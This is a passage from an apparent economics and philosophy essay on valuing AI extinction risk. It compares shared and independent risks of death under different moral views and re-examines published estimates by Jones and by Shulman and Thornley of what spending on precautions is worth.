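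The value of 2 for $f$ comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), which considers a single future generation as large as the present one. Jones assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. Future people therefore add twice the value of the present population's remaining lives, which triples what is at stake. Our shared 1% risk of extinction then has an expected loss of 0.03, so a utilitarian should consider it as bad as independent risks of 3%.

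The comparison can go the other way for a person who gives no weight to future lives and so sets $f$ at 0. Scattered deaths leave billions of survivors, many of them bereaved. If the grief and hardship caused by each death added up to a tenth of what the victim lost, the independent 1% risks would have a loss of 0.011. The shared risk would have a loss of only 0.01, because nobody would be left to grieve. An additive evaluator who counts harm to survivors but ignores future people should therefore consider the risk of extinction slightly less bad. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs to count something beyond the well-being of present people, such as future lives or the end of human history as bad in itself.

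Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, observe that many people reject the claim that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. This disagreement affects which precautions seem worthwhile. For example, they discuss refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a disaster. A refuge for a few thousand people hardly changes $s$ and doesn't change $q$ at all. Its main benefit is to reduce $x$, which is worth little to someone whose $f$ is close to 0.

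The formula also covers outcomes in which nobody dies. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from *permanent human disempowerment*, in which people might survive and even prosper but would lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's future. In that case $s$ and $x$ are 0, so the result depends only on $\ell$. If disempowerment were a fifth as bad for each person as death, a 5% chance of it would be as bad for present people as a 1% chance of extinction. An egalitarian would have no extra complaint if disempowerment made everyone equally badly off.

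### When these effects outweigh a preference for a shared fate

An egalitarian who prefers shared fates can also care about future people. Fleurbaey's criterion assumes a fixed population, so the egalitarian must also assume a way to combine the two concerns. The simplest way is to apply the criterion to people now alive and subtract the value of any future lives lost.

She can then calculate how large $f$ must be before she considers the shared risk worse. Suppose that, when she ignores future people, she regards the independent 1% risks as equivalent to a shared risk of $t$. Taking future people into account multiplies the loss from a shared risk by $1+f$, so the shared 1% risk becomes the worse of the two when

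$$f > \frac{t}{1\%} - 1.$$

The threshold depends on how much she dislikes inequality and how well off the dead are:

| | Shared risk as bad as independent 1% risks | Value of $f$ above which the shared 1% risk is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, lifetime well-being 0.5 if dead | 1.17% | 0.17 |
| Square root, well-being 0 if dead | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| Expected maximin, well-being 0 if dead | 100% | 99 |

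The threshold in the bottom row is so high because somebody is almost certain to die under the independent risks, and expected maximin then gives the outcome a value of 0. Jones's single future generation, with an $f$ of 2, reverses the preference in the other two rows, but reversing it for expected maximin would require a much larger future. Jones cites the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who emphasise that trillions of people might live in the future. If we add up the value of those lives, and each is worth as much as one present person's remaining life, even 1 trillion of them would make $f$ 125.

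When a catastrophe would kill only some people, harms to survivors can reverse a preference for it over independent risks. If survivors lose nothing, the egalitarian in the top row slightly prefers a 2% chance that half the population dies (value 0.9946) to independent 1% risks (0.9942). That advantage disappears if the catastrophe harms each survivor about a tenth as much as death would. A disaster that killed 4 billion people could easily harm the others more than that, though scattered deaths would also do some harm to survivors.

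A moderate egalitarian will often agree with a catastrophe-averse regulator about AI, provided she gives some weight to future lives or expects a partial catastrophe to harm survivors badly. But if she thinks any catastrophe is certain to end in extinction, and gives no weight to future people or to the end of human history, she has neither reason to agree and will still prefer the shared risk.

### What published calculations assume

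Jones's model of AI risk has one representative agent, who stands in for everyone. The agent chooses how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction, with the aim of making

$$u(c) + (1-\delta)\,\beta V$$

as large as possible. Here $c$ is consumption now, $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $\beta$ is a discount factor and $V$ is the value of the agent's remaining life. Spending more reduces both $c$ and $\delta$. This is one person's expected utility, so the formula gives the same result whether the agent would die alone or with everybody else.

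Jones explicitly models extinction risk in the same way as mortality from Covid-19, adapting a model he and two colleagues used to estimate what society would pay to avoid Covid deaths. In his model, a 1% risk of death has the same importance in both cases, even though the pandemic killed only some people and extinction would kill everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than the US's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

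Jones finds that, in his baseline case, it would be best to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade to reduce a 1% risk of extinction. This figure counts only people now alive, so it would be the same for independent 1% risks of death that spending could reduce just as effectively. Adding the single future generation raises the figure to 29.5%, and only this version distinguishes extinction from scattered deaths. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, a forum post that extends an earlier paper by Jones, explicitly takes the perspective of a total utilitarian planner.

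Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they conclude that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. They conservatively assume that a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, which makes the precautions worth $646 billion.

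The $7 million value is the low end of a range that the US Department of Transportation uses to evaluate safety policies. Economists infer such values from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, for example by observing how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. Multiplying this value by the expected number of lives saved assumes that it makes no difference whether people would have died together. When Shulman and Thornley mention correlation in their estimate of the total risk, they mean correlation between hazards, such as nuclear war and AI, not between people's deaths. Jones doesn't discuss correlation between people's deaths.

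We can change the evaluation function to see how much this omission matters. Suppose $7 million is the right value for preventing a scattered death, and a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. The square-root egalitarian considers small risks of such a catastrophe about 72% as bad as scattered deaths with the same expected toll. She would therefore value the precautions at about $467 billion, or about $593 billion if the dead have a lifetime well-being of 0.5. The evaluator who weights states with $r(p) = p^2$ considers the catastrophe about twice as bad as the scattered deaths, so she would value the precautions at about $1.29 trillion.

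The precautions are worth their cost of $400 billion on all of these views, even without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion therefore still holds under either change to the evaluation function. But if equally effective precautions cost $800 billion, they would be worthwhile for the evaluator who gives more weight to the worst states but not for the utilitarian or the egalitarian.
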